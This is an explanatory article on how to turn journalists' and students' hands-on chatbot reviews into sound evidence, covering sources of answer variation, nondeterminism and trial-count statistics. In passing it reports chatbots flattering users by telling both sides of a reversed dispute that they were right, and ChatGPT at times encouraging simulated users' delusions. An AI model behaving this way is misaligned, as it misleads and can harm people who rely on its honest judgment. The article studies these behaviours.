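# Hands-on reviews by students and journalists as evidence of how consumer AI products behave

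## What hands-on reviews are and what they are used to claim

A hands-on review of an AI product is a published account of the product's behaviour by someone who has used it and has no access to its internals. For example, on 29 September 2023, a school bus crashed on the M53 motorway in Britain, and the journalist Marina Adami asked ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, about it to see how it handled news. OpenAI had announced web browsing for paying subscribers two days earlier. The BBC's phone app had reported two deaths 50 minutes before she asked. ChatGPT's answer described the crash but left out the deaths, and when she asked directly whether anyone had died, it replied that nobody had so far. An hour later she got the same result. The deaths first appeared in an answer two and a half hours after the BBC's alert. Adami published the exchanges, with screenshots, in the Reuters Institute's *ChatGPT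 is now online*, and called the piece an impressionistic first look, not academic research.

Columnists, student writers and YouTube reviewers do much the same, and so do specialists. *From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 51 volunteers about "vibe-testing", which means judging an AI system by trying one's own questions on it. About 82% had done it, and 86% had come across a system that felt very different from what its scores on standard tests would suggest. The volunteers were recruited through social media and nearly all had technical backgrounds, so the figures cannot be generalized to the public. But they show that people who know the official scores still want to try a system for themselves.

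### The product and the model inside it

Adami tested a product, and the model (GPT-4, in her case) was one part of it. A model is the trained network that produces text or images. The product also includes the system prompt, filters, search, memory and the app itself. The system prompt is a set of instructions that the company places before the user's message, usually without the user seeing them.

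Consumers use an AI product through its interface, meaning the app or website. Developers and most researchers use the API, a programming connection through which they query a model directly. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), an audit of the shopping advice that chatbots give, explains that the interface captures what users actually see but gives a tester little control over how the answer is produced, while the API lets the tester specify the model and hold its settings fixed. The audit used both, on the grounds that neither could replace the other.

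The best methodological argument for hands-on reviews is that they test the product people use, including the parts around the model. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke, 2025) discusses auditors who cannot query a chatbot automatically and so build a copy of it on the same model. Its example is Khanmigo, Khan Academy's tutoring chatbot, which uses a calculator for arithmetic. A copy without the calculator may make arithmetic errors that no pupil would ever see, and an auditor would have to discard them. The copy may also lack the real system prompt and filters. A reviewer who opens the app avoids these problems.

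A trial is one prompt, or one whole conversation, run once and scored, so ten questions in one chat are not ten separate trials. Adami's follow-up about deaths, for example, was part of the same trial as her opening question, because ChatGPT answered it from the newspaper article it had already found.

### Five claims

Reviews support, or try to support, five different claims. The examples here are invented.

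- A behaviour can occur: "The chatbot's answer recommended a painkiller that does not exist."
- It occurs this often: "One in five of its answers about medicines is wrong."
- One product is worse than another: "It invents more medicines than its main rival."
- A product has changed: "It has become more careless since the spring update."
- There is a reason for the behaviour: "It invents medicines because the company trained it to please people."

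One authentic transcript proves the first claim but none of the other four. It also refutes a company's promise that its product will never do such a thing. But a reviewer who spends an afternoon trying to get the product to make up a painkiller, and fails, has not shown that it cannot do so.

An authentic transcript has to be complete as well as unforged. Adami found that ChatGPT took no side when she asked about the legal cases against Donald Trump, or even when she asked leading questions about blame in the war between Israel and Hamas. But when she told it to write a column in the style of a Trump supporter, it produced a one-sided column. A screenshot of that column without her instruction would show real output but still mislead readers.

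A claim about how often something happens requires knowing how many cases were tried. Adami tried two breaking stories. ChatGPT answered badly about the crash, but its answer about the second story, the government's cuts to the HS2 railway, was correct within five minutes of the BBC's alert. These results don't show that ChatGPT was late on half of all news, because two stories are too few. The rate also depends on which questions are asked. A reviewer who picks questions likely to cause trouble will measure a rate that ordinary users don't experience, although picking them that way is sensible for the first claim.

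To rank two products, a tester must put the same questions to both at about the same time and judge the answers by the same rules. Even then, the ranking can depend on which questions and rules the tester chooses. Itzhak and colleagues compared pairs of models on standard programming problems, with language models as judges. When the judges took the viewpoint of an imagined beginner, GPT-5.1 beat the smaller GPT-OSS-20B in 3% of comparisons on the original wording of the problems. After the researchers rewrote the problems to suit that beginner, GPT-5.1 won 77%. It won only 6% after a neutral rewording, so the personal framing mattered more than the change of words. The size of the swing calls for some caution because GPT-5.1 and GPT-OSS-20B were two of the three judges, the check against human judges was inconclusive for the rewritten problems, and the experiment covered only coding. But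 a reviewer who declares a winner after trying tasks from her own working day has also chosen what to ask and what counts as a good answer, so the winner may be the better product only for her.

To show that a product has changed, a reviewer needs to test it on two dates with the same method, running enough trials each time to distinguish a real change from the ordinary variation in a chatbot's answers. The reviewer also needs to consider what else could have changed the results. ChatGPT's answer about the crash changed during that afternoon, most likely because newer reports had become available to its search, so the product itself may not have changed.

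The last claim needs the strongest evidence. Adami guessed that the deaths might be missing because of a delay, a cautious approach, a technology not yet perfected, or something in the nature of the story. Other explanations fit just as well. For example, the search engine may have held an old copy of the BBC's page. Nobody can tell which explanation is right just by using the product, and testers with far more equipment have the same problem. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) audited ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through both interface and API. They conclude that unless researchers can intervene in one layer of a product at a time, they cannot tell whether a shift in behaviour comes from a new model version, revised instructions, another component, or a combination of these.

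A reviewer also can't confirm an answer's sources by asking the chatbot. Adami asked whether one answer had relied only on an article in the *Telegraph*, and the chatbot said yes. That reply was also generated text, and she had no log to check it against.

### What product testing assumes

Hands-on reviews of chatbots take much of their form, and some of their authority, from consumer product testing. The American non-profit Consumer Reports has tested products since 1936. It says in *Research & Testing* that its shoppers, some of them anonymous, buy every product at full retail price from the places where consumers buy, and that its laboratories test the products by protocols meant to recreate ordinary use. Buying the products at retail prevents makers from sending in unusually good samples.

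Product testing assumes, usually correctly, that one unit of a product behaves much like the next, and much like itself the day after. Vox's *Inside Consumer Reports* describes testers running dishwashers through the same test twice, and more often if the results disagree. Staff explained in AppleInsider's *Inside Consumer Reports* that testers expect two laptop battery runs to land within about 5% of each other, such as 16 hours and 16.3, and do a third run when the gap is wider. Consumer Reports allows for some variation by buying paint and food in several parts of the country, because these differ by region, and by surveying owners to learn how products hold up over years. Still, for most machines, a handful of runs on a bought sample can show how other units will behave.

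In December 2016, *Here's Why You Should Wait a Year for the New MacBook Pro* (Pressman, 2016) reported that a 13-inch MacBook Pro lasted 16 hours, 12.75 hours and 3.75 hours in three consecutive battery tests at Consumer Reports. A reviewer who ran only one test could have praised the battery or condemned it, depending on the result. Consumer Reports withheld its recommendation, the first time it had done so for a MacBook. In a statement quoted by MacDailyNews (2017), it said the new MacBook Pros were the only laptops among the 140 in its ratings with such inconsistent results.

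The Consumer Reports testers sent Apple several rounds of diagnostic data. Apple attributed the swings in battery life to a developer setting that the testers had switched on in the Safari browser, which triggered an intermittent bug, according to the company's statement in AppleInsider's *Consumer Reports now recommends MacBook Pro after Apple software fix*. Apple released a software update on 9 January 2017. Consumer Reports then repeated its tests by the same protocol and found that all three laptops performed well, so it had good reason to say that the product had changed. Its original tests had shown only that something was wrong, and the explanation of the fault came from Apple, which had the code.

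Inconsistent results were a scandal for a laptop, but they are normal for a chatbot. The same question can bring different answers because the model chooses its words partly at random. Wang and colleagues note that a company may also send different accounts or requests to different variants of a model without disclosing it, and that companies generally don't reveal which exact version produced an answer. A tester also can't buy a chatbot and keep it for retesting, as the laboratory did with the three laptops it tested again in January. Only screenshots remain of the ChatGPT that Adami used in 2023.

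Consumer Reports could reasonably refuse to rate a battery when there was no single right number. A chatbot tester who followed that rule would never publish, because a chatbot's results vary from one trial to the next. The tester has to report that variation, as a rate or a range, and run more trials than a dishwasher test requires.

### What algorithm auditing adds

The other tradition began with studies of people. In the 1970s, economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development developed the audit study to detect racial discrimination in housing. In a well-known later version, researchers send employers equivalent résumés with different names, such as "Emily" and "Lakisha", and randomly choose which employer gets which. If the résumés with "Emily" get more replies, researchers can conclude that the name caused the difference without knowing how any employer made the decision.

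Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014), in *Auditing Algorithms*, proposed to turn the method on internet platforms. Metaxa, Park and colleagues (2021), in a survey also called *Auditing Algorithms*, describe the field that followed as understanding such systems "from the outside in". Sandvig and colleagues distinguished five designs:

| Design | What the auditor does |
|---|---|
| Code audit | Reads the program itself |
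| Noninvasive user audit | Asks users what they saw, or collects their records with consent |
| Scraping audit | Sends repeated automated queries and records the results |
| Sock puppet audit | Uses programs that pose as users with different traits |
| Crowdsourced audit | Recruits many people, paid or volunteer, to carry out set tasks |

They had little hope for the code audit, because companies guard their code and nobody can predict how a complicated program will behave just by reading it. They thought the crowdsourced audit was the most promising, partly because hiring a person to use a website carries less legal risk than sending a program to do it.

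Sandvig and colleagues are skeptical of testing by one person. They accept that trial and error can catch some harms; one researcher had found that Google placed its own health service first in his searches. But a platform that personalises its results shows each person something different, and one odd recommendation could have many causes. It becomes a public problem when it is part of a widespread pattern, and they doubt that a few research assistants could run enough tests to find one. They were writing about search engines and recommendation systems, but the argument applies more strongly to chatbots because their answers vary at random.

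Auditing can reveal causes that product testing doesn't. A tester who changes one thing in the question and assigns the versions at random can show that a user's stated age or name alters the answer. This identifies what in the input makes the difference, but not which part of the product responds to it.

Reporting and algorithm auditing have long been closely related. Because an algorithm audit usually targets one company, Sandvig and colleagues thought it might resemble investigative journalism more than a survey. *The Algorithms Beat*, by Diakopoulos, describes a journalistic speciality of this kind, with ProPublica's 2016 "Machine Bias" series as a leading case. A casual observation can also start a formal study. *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) recounts how the researcher Latanya Sweeney found her own name linked with an arrest record during an ordinary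 search, then audited Google's advertising. According to teaching slides from Penn HCI, she found that the ads were 25% more likely to suggest an arrest record for Black-sounding names than for white-sounding ones. Her first search showed that such an ad could appear, but she needed the audit to measure the difference between the two groups of names.

Informal tests of chatbots now fall into several kinds. A single journalist uses a product for a while and writes about it. Students do the same for campus papers and class projects, or as young auditors of products aimed at their age group. In a persona test, the tester pretends to be another kind of user, such as a child, to see whether the safeguards work. In a question-set audit, testers, often journalists in a newsroom, ask one or more products a list of questions fixed in advance and score every answer by written rules. Ordinary users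 pool their complaints and screenshots, which Shen and colleagues call everyday auditing. In a controlled comparison, the tester changes one thing, such as whether the question goes through the app or the API, and keeps everything else as constant as possible.

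## Why the same chatbot gives different answers to the same question

A message typed into a chatbot app passes through several stages before an answer comes back, and a difference at any of them can change the answer. The company's servers send the message to some version of the model, along with the system prompt and sometimes stored facts about the user or pages from a web search. The model then writes an answer by a partly random procedure, and a filter may check the answer before the user sees it. The company can also change any of these stages from one week to the next.

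Wang and colleagues drew up a list of such stages for their audit of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, because they had to decide which ones they could hold constant. Someone who has only the app has less control:

| Cause of variation | What an app user can see | What an app user can do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Routing to a model version or experiment group | The model's name, at most | Keep to one account and one plan |
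| System prompt | Usually nothing, apart from copies that others have published | Nothing |
| Memory and past chats | Saved memories, in the settings | Switch memory off or use a temporary chat |
| Web search | Usually the links in the answer | Switch it off, in some apps |
| Sampling | Only that repeated answers differ | Nothing |
| Filters | A refusal or a missing answer | Nothing |
| Silent updates | Nothing | Test again on another date |

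### From the app to the model

Routing determines which version of the model answers. Besides using the undisclosed variants mentioned above, a company may treat subscribers and free users differently. Wang and colleagues looked for differences between three accounts on the same plan. From each account, they asked the apps the same 200 multiple-choice questions about social stereotypes three times. In Claude and Gemini, the accounts' scores differed by little more than a percentage point. In ChatGPT, two accounts scored about 94% and the third 90.7%, a gap that could have been chance. These results are only weak evidence against routing by account because the test used so few accounts. If a company gave a variant to 5% of its users, there would be an 86% chance that none of three randomly chosen accounts had it.

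Many users get much the same system prompt, so it can't easily explain why two of them get different answers on the same afternoon. But it seems to make answers less stable. Wang and colleagues added publicly circulating copies of the companies' system prompts to questions sent through the API. Two runs of the same question then got the same score 95.4% of the time, compared with 97.2% without the prompt. The copies may have been incomplete or out of date, and the researchers didn't establish why a fixed text would have this effect.

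With memory switched on, the app adds saved facts, or pieces of earlier chats, to what the user has typed, so two people who type the same sentence may send the model quite different texts. Personalisation means the changes in answers that result from this added text and from account details. A tester can switch memory off or use a temporary chat. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026), a study of how ChatGPT responds to people with delusional ideas, used temporary chats to keep one test conversation from influencing the next. A company could still recognise a browser by its cookies or settings, so Wang and colleagues opened a new browser profile for every run.

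Web search adds text that changes independently of the model, which is probably why ChatGPT's answer about the M53 crash changed within an afternoon. Wang and colleagues switched search off in ChatGPT and Claude but found no way to do so in Gemini, so they began their Gemini prompts with a request not to search. Gemini could ignore that request, and including it made the prompts slightly different from those given to ChatGPT and Claude.

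### Sampling and temperature

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score. The software turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random according to them. That token joins the text, and the procedure starts again. If $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, and $T$ is a setting known as the temperature, the probability of drawing that token is

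$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

The sum runs over all the tokens, so that the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose a health chatbot has to grade someone's heart with a single letter, and only two letters are likely: "F", with a score of 2, and "B", with a score of 1. At a temperature of 1, exp(2) is about 7.39 and exp(1) is about 2.72, so "F" has a probability of 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 73%, and "B" has about 27%. At a temperature of 0.5, dividing the scores by the temperature doubles them to 4 and 2, and the probabilities become about 88% and 12%. As the temperature falls towards 0, the probability of "F" approaches 100%. By convention, at a temperature of exactly 0 the software always picks the token with the highest score.

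Two people with identical records who asked this chatbot for a grade would get different letters 39% of the time at a temperature of 1, and 21% of the time at 0.5. Neither would notice anything odd. If the model gives the letter before the explanation, it writes the explanation to fit the letter, so a person who gets an "F" reads a list of reasons for an "F".

Answers to many questions vary much less than this. If the leading token scores six points higher than the only alternative, it has a probability of 99.8% at a temperature of 1, so lowering the temperature hardly changes the answer. That may be why Wang and colleagues saw no significant change in accuracy when they tried temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 0.7 through the API on two sets of multiple-choice questions. Repeated runs agreed about 98% of the time. A grade for someone's heart is less settled, and there may be no token with a large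 lead.

Developers can often set the temperature when they use the API. In consumer apps the company chooses it, and a reviewer generally can't find out what it is.

### Why a temperature of 0 doesn't settle it

The same prompt can produce different answers even at a temperature of 0, a setting that should remove chance. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), the American AI company Thinking Machines Lab traced most of this variation to how busy the server is.

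The explanation starts with rounding. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. If a computer adds 0.1 to $10^{20}$ and then subtracts $10^{20}$, it gets 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. If it subtracts $10^{20}$ from $10^{20}$ first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. A model computes its scores using an enormous number of such additions.

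A chatbot's answer can depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment, because servers process many users' requests together in batches. When the batch size changes, the chips may divide up the sums differently and add the numbers in a different order, which slightly changes the scores of the possible next tokens. Usually this has no effect, but when two tokens are almost tied, it can change which one scores higher, and all the later text builds on that token.

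A common explanation for the different answers was that many processors work in parallel and finish in an unpredictable order. To test this, Thinking Machines Lab ran the same large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics chip and got identical results every time. The company says the calculations that produce a model's answer don't normally depend on which processor finishes first.

The company then asked Qwen3-235B, an open model from the Chinese firm Alibaba, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a temperature of 0, and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York", and 8 gave it as "New York City". Both are true, but the texts differed from that point on. When the company changed the software so that the size of the batch no longer affected the order of the additions,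 all 1,000 texts were identical.

The change increased the running time in one speed test from 26 seconds to 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% for a later version. Identical answers are therefore possible, but app users can't request them. Identical answers also wouldn't be more accurate. In the grading example, a temperature of 0 would give everyone the "F" and hide that "B" was a serious possibility.

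### Filters and silent updates

A filter may act on the user's message before the model responds, or block or replace the model's answer afterward. App users see only the result, so they may not be able to tell whether a refusal came from the model or a filter. Sampled answers differ in wording, so one answer to a question may trigger a filter when another doesn't.

A silent update is a change that the company makes to the model, the system prompt or another part of the product without announcing it. Kirgis and colleagues appear to have found one. They held 20-turn conversations in which a second model played a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas, and they graded how far ChatGPT encouraged those ideas or pushed back. They tested the same API endpoint (the address to which developers send requests for a particular model) two months apart and found that its behaviour had completely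 reversed. The endpoints in the study had names ending in "latest", so developers could expect the version behind them to change, but the names didn't show when or how it had changed.

### Wording and earlier messages

Reviewers often change a few words when they repeat a question, which can also change the answer. When the American fact-checking organisation PolitiFact (2023) put 40 claims to the free version of ChatGPT, the ratings changed with the phrasing and order of the questions, and sometimes even when the question was exactly the same. ChatGPT found no record of either of two invented quotations, but it rated the one attributed to Kamala Harris "categorically" false and declined to rate the one attributed to Marjorie Taylor Greene. PolitiFact didn't report how many ratings changed, so its test shows that ChatGPT's ratings could vary in this way in 2023, but not how often they did.

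Some changes of wording matter far more than others, as the coding comparison by Itzhak and colleagues showed.

Wang and colleagues give more recent figures on a related problem, that a chatbot may side with whoever is telling the story. They took 100 posts from "Am I the Asshole?", an online forum where people describe a quarrel and ask who was in the wrong, and paired each with a version rewritten to reverse the asker's moral position. In about a third of the pairs, on average, the apps told the writers of both versions that they were in the right. The rate ranged from 21% for Gemini 3 Flash Thinking to 56% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Reversing who is at fault is a bigger change than rewording a question, but the result matters for any reviewer who asks a chatbot about her own dispute, because she will naturally describe it from her own side.

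Earlier messages in a chat affect the answer because the app normally sends them to the model again with each new one. Asking a question twice in the same chat is therefore not a true repeat, because the second time the model also receives its own first answer. It may stick to that answer, or back away from it because the user has asked again.

*The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (Wang, Ho and Koyejo, 2025) measured how much an earlier conversation can change a model's answers. (Its lead author, Angelina Wang, is not the Jennifer Wang who led the audit of the apps.) The researchers put 514 multiple-choice questions to two models through the API. In ten runs the model received only the question, and in ten others it first received a chat taken from a collection of real users' conversations. For 23% of the questions with GPT-4o mini, and 25% with Gemini 2.0 Flash, the runs with a chat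 produced at least one answer that had not appeared in the ten plain runs. Ten more plain runs would also have produced some new answers by chance, so these figures overstate the effect. Gemini's total scores were lower in the runs with a chat than in any of the plain runs, which is harder to attribute to chance.

In the audit of the apps, by contrast, accuracy was about the same whether Wang and colleagues sent 200 questions one after another or each in a new chat. The two findings are compatible because individual answers can change while the total score stays the same.

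A chatbot's behaviour can also change over a long conversation. Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5 in the app and found that they referred the simulated user to outside help at similar rates over 20 turns, but at different points. ChatGPT-4o's referrals peaked at the fourth turn. A reviewer who stops after five messages could therefore honestly report a different impression of the same product from one who continues to twenty.

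### Ten answers to each of 719 questions

*Unstable Intelligence* (Cicek, Ulu and colleagues, 2025) measured how often ChatGPT's answer changed when the wording of the question stayed the same. The team, led by Mesut Cicek of Washington State University, took 719 hypotheses from 127 marketing and management journal articles, asked ChatGPT whether each was true or false, and checked its answers against the articles' findings. They gave the same prompt ten times per hypothesis, in mid-2024 with GPT-3.5 and in mid-2025 with GPT-5 mini. Accuracy rose from 76.5% to 80%.

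Washington State University wrote in its press release, *AI gets a D*, that ChatGPT "consistently estimated only 73% of the statements accurately". A reader could easily conclude that ChatGPT changed its answer on the other 27%. In the paper, however, 72.9% is the share of hypotheses that ChatGPT got right in all ten runs. The remainder includes those that it got wrong every time:

| Result over ten runs | 2024 | 2025 |
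|---|---|---|
| Right all ten times | 66.3% | 72.9% |
| Wrong all ten times | 13.9% | 13.9% |
| Some right, some wrong | 19.8% | 13.2% |

In 2025, ChatGPT gave the same answer every time for 86.8% of the 719 hypotheses and changed its answer at least once on the other 95 or so. Cicek said in the press release that there were "several cases where there were five true, five false".

A chatbot's consistency is worth little if it gives the same answer to every question. In 2025, ChatGPT was right about only 16.4% of the hypotheses that the research had not supported, because it tended to answer "true" whatever the hypothesis was. Given that figure, its overall accuracy of 80% was possible only if at least 76% of the hypotheses were true. A program that always answered "true" would therefore have scored at least 76% with perfect consistency.

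Cicek and colleagues don't report whether each repeat began in a new chat. If it didn't, the ten answers were not independent. They also tested only ChatGPT, and consistency differs between products. In *Jagged competencies*, researchers gave ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral the same prompts about the same documents over fifteen weeks and found that they differed significantly in reliability and consistency.

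Both models that Cicek and colleagues used are now old. Wang and colleagues tested apps in the spring of 2026 and found that two runs of the same question got the same score 94.8% of the time on average. The rate varied widely by kind of question. GPT-5.4 Thinking, in the ChatGPT app, reached 98.1% on school science questions but only 77.5% on a test in which the model picks one of two words to complete a sentence.

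### The same prompts from 800 accounts

Repeating prompts on a researcher's account can't show what other people's accounts would produce. For their main experiment, Wang, Ho and Koyejo recruited 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research. The participants logged in to their own accounts, pasted 13 prompts into new chats, and copied the answers into a survey. The researchers asked them to use GPT-4o mini or Gemini 2.0 Flash, and sent the same prompts to both models through the API at a temperature of 1.

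One prompt was "What are some companies I might like? Please list five." Tesla appeared in 93% of the API runs and 35% of the user sessions, and Patagonia in 91% and 37%. The paper doesn't specify which of the two models these figures come from. A tester who had used only the API would have concluded that nearly everyone gets Tesla. The answers users got also varied more than the API's on the other eight requests for recommendations, on topics such as films, restaurants and credit cards. On one college medicine question, the user sessions produced all four possible answers, although the researchers had picked that question because the API's answers to it already varied.

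It's unclear how much of the difference came from memory. The researchers told ChatGPT users to switch memory on, but the accounts also differed in subscription plan and custom instructions (standing requests a user writes for the chatbot). Users were supposed to start new chats, but 4 of the 32 conversations the researchers could check contained earlier messages. The users were also on the app, which has its own system prompt, while the comparison runs went through the API. A group with memory switched off would have helped separate the effect of the app from that of personalisation, but the experiment didn't have one.

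Another part of the study gives some support to personalisation as a cause. The researchers added invented user descriptions, such as a mayor who wants to improve public health in a village, before the prompts and sent them through the API. The recommendations tended to vary even more than those in the real users' sessions. Personal details can therefore produce this much variation even without the app, though that doesn't prove they did so in the participants' accounts.

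The models are several generations old, so the percentages for Tesla and Patagonia are weak evidence about current products. The participants may also have been unusual, since 1,606 people started the survey and only 800 finished it. Some who dropped out didn't want to log in to a chatbot account or found the chatbot too slow.

### What repeats on one account leave out

A tester who asks the same question twenty times in an afternoon, each time in a new chat, gets a fair picture of the variation from sampling and server load. Search results may also shift a little in that time. But all twenty answers come from one account, with one plan and one set of memories, and probably from one experiment group and one version of the product. If the tester's saved memories mention hiking and the chatbot recommends Patagonia all twenty times, that result may be true only of people who have told the chatbot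 that they hike.

Switching memory off prevents earlier conversations from affecting the answers, but the tester then sees the product as it behaves for people who have memory off, and many users leave it on. She needs answers from other people's accounts to learn how much the account matters, and answers from other dates to detect an update. Without these comparisons, two careful reviewers can each ask the same question twenty times and publish opposite answers, even though both accurately report what they saw.

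## How many trials a test needs and what the tester should record

Suppose a chatbot recommends a nonexistent painkiller in 10% of its answers about pain. Two reviewers could each run ten trials, and one could find an invented drug while the other finds none, without either making a mistake. If the trials are independent, a reviewer who runs ten will find at least one invented drug about 65% of the time and none about 35% of the time.

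Call the probability that one trial shows the behaviour p. The probability that it doesn't is then 1 − p. If the trials are independent, meaning that the result of one has no effect on the others, the probability that all n of them miss the behaviour is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. The chance of seeing the behaviour at least once is whatever remains:

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With p at 10% and ten trials, 0.9 to the tenth power is about 0.35, so the reviewer has a 65% chance of catching the invented drug. Rarer behaviours need far more trials:

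| True rate | Chance that 10 trials show it | Trials for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.9% | 5 |
| 10% | 65% | 29 |
| 5% | 40% | 59 |
| 1% | 10% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 2,995 |

Even a failure rate of 0.1% matters in a popular product. If a million people asked about pain, about 1,000 of them would get an answer naming an invented drug, yet a reviewer working alone would almost certainly miss the problem.

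### When every answer is fine

If a reviewer runs 20 trials and sees no invented drug, the results are still compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%. This is the usual upper 95% bound, the rate at which 20 clean answers in a row would happen only 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)^20 = 0.05 gives p = 13.9%.

Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derive the general formula for small drug trials, where doctors face the same problem. With a 95% bound, it is

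$$p_{\text{upper}} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

For more than about 30 trials, 3/n is a good approximation, so after 100 clean answers the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. Carter and Woolson warn against concluding that a treatment is harmless because a few patients had no bad reaction. But a small trial can rule out a very high rate. In their example, a cancer drug damages the hearing of up to 31% of patients. If seven patients also receive a protective treatment and none loses hearing, the doctors can be 90% confident that the rate with the treatment is below 31%.

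The calculation assumes that the tester would have noticed a failure. When a study reports no harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thorough the study's detection methods were, as well as how many patients it followed. A reviewer who doesn't look up each drug name may read 20 answers, miss two made-up names, and report no failures.

### One question each

Many comparisons of chatbots put the same question to two products and print the answers side by side. Suppose product A gives a bad answer 30% of the time and product B 10% of the time, so B really is much better. With one trial each, the possible results are:

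| | B's answer is good (90%) | B's answer is bad (10%) |
|---|---|---|
| A's answer is good (70%) | 63%: tie | 7%: A looks better |
| A's answer is bad (30%) | 27%: B looks better | 3%: tie |

The test ends in a tie 66% of the time. The better product wins 27% of the time and the worse one 7%, so when there is a winner, it is the worse product about one time in five.

Ten trials of each product are much more reliable than one but can still mislead. B looks better 81% of the time, the products tie 12% of the time, and A comes out ahead 7% of the time. A comes out ahead as often as with one trial because most of the former ties have become correct results. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing models, notes that when one model is tested twice, its results can differ by more than the reported gap between two models.

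Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for planning how many trials a comparison needs. For independent trials that the tester scores as good or bad, it becomes

$$n = (1.96+0.84)^2\,\frac{p_A(1-p_A)+p_B(1-p_B)}{(p_A-p_B)^2}$$

Here n is the number of trials per product. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when the products are equally good, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Telling a rate of 30% from a rate of 10% takes about 59 trials of each product. Telling 30% from 20% takes about 290, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the number. In Miller's example, detecting a difference of three percentage points takes 969 questions. A single reviewer can therefore hope to detect only large differences.

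A tester can get a more precise comparison from the same number of trials by giving both products the same questions. Some questions are hard for every chatbot, and comparing the products question by question removes much of the variation caused by differences in difficulty. In one of Miller's examples, this reduces the variance of the estimated difference by a third.

A simple version of the paired comparison needs no software. The reviewer ignores ties and counts each product's wins on the remaining questions. If the products were equally good, each of those questions would be like a coin toss. One product or the other would win all of five questions about 6% of the time, and all of six about 3% of the time. The smallest result that passes the usual 5% standard is therefore six wins to none.

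### Confidence intervals

A confidence interval gives the range of true rates that fit the observed result reasonably well. If testers calculated 95% intervals for many separate tests, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. The textbook formula for a proportion is

$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

where p̂ is the observed rate. It fails in exactly the kind of test that reviewers run. With no bad answers in 20, the interval has zero width, as if the reviewer had proved that the chatbot never errs. With two bad answers in 20, the interval runs from about −3% to 23%, though no rate can be negative.

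Miller recommends intervals of this kind for evaluations with many questions. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that testers with fewer than a few hundred questions should use something else. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the textbook formula when samples are large.) They simulated 80,000 sets of test results for which they knew the true rate, with between 3 and 100 questions in each set. Even at 100 questions, the textbook 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and they did worse on smaller tests. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which the American statistician Edwin Wilson published in 1927:

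$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}},\qquad z=1.96$$

The Wilson interval stays between 0 and 100%, and its width never shrinks to zero. For an observed rate of 10%, it gives these ranges:

| Bad answers | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 2% to 40% |
| 2 of 20 | 3% to 30% |
| 10 of 100 | 6% to 17% |
| 50 of 500 | 8% to 13% |

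When none of 20 answers is bad, the interval runs from 0 to 16%. The upper end is slightly higher than the 14% bound above, mainly because a two-sided interval splits its 5% error between the two ends.

The interval covers only chance variation. Miller's method treats the questions as a random draw from a much larger set, but a reviewer who writes her own hasn't drawn them at random. *Generative AI chatbots as sources of phimosis-related consumer health information* tested four chatbots in July 2026 on 15 queries taken from Google Trends, and it acknowledges that its statistical results are conditional on those queries. The interval also doesn't cover accounts or dates that the reviewer didn't test.

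### Answers from the same conversation

Sixty answers from six ten-turn conversations carry much less information than 60 answers from separate chats, because each answer can depend on the ones before it. A chatbot that invents a drug in its third answer may well mention it again in its fourth.

Statisticians measure this resemblance with a correlation, r. It is 0 when two answers from the same conversation are no more alike than answers from different ones, and 1 when all the answers in a conversation get the same score. Suppose each answer's score has variance v and a conversation has m answers. The variance of their total would be mv if they were independent. Correlation adds rv for each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs of answers, so the total is

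$$mv + m(m-1)rv = mv\,[1+(m-1)r]$$

Dividing the number of answers by the factor in brackets, called the design effect, gives the effective sample size. With ten turns per conversation and r = 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, so the 60 answers carry about as much information as 16 independent ones. If r were 1, they would carry only as much information as six, one for each conversation.

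The value of 0.3 is an assumption. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* reports that most correlations of this kind lie between 0 and 0.20, though the range is very wide. Those are correlations between people in the same group. Answers in a chat could be more alike, since the model's earlier answers are part of the input for each new one. Even at r = 0.1, the 60 answers would give only about as much information as 32 independent ones.

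Miller measured the effect of this grouping on a standard reading test that asks several questions about each passage. The correct standard error, which determines the width of the confidence interval, was about three times the one calculated as if the questions were independent. Since the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, the test gave about as much information as one with a ninth as many independent questions.

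The easiest solution is to score each conversation once, for example by whether the chatbot recommended an invented drug at any point. The reviewer can then report six trials.

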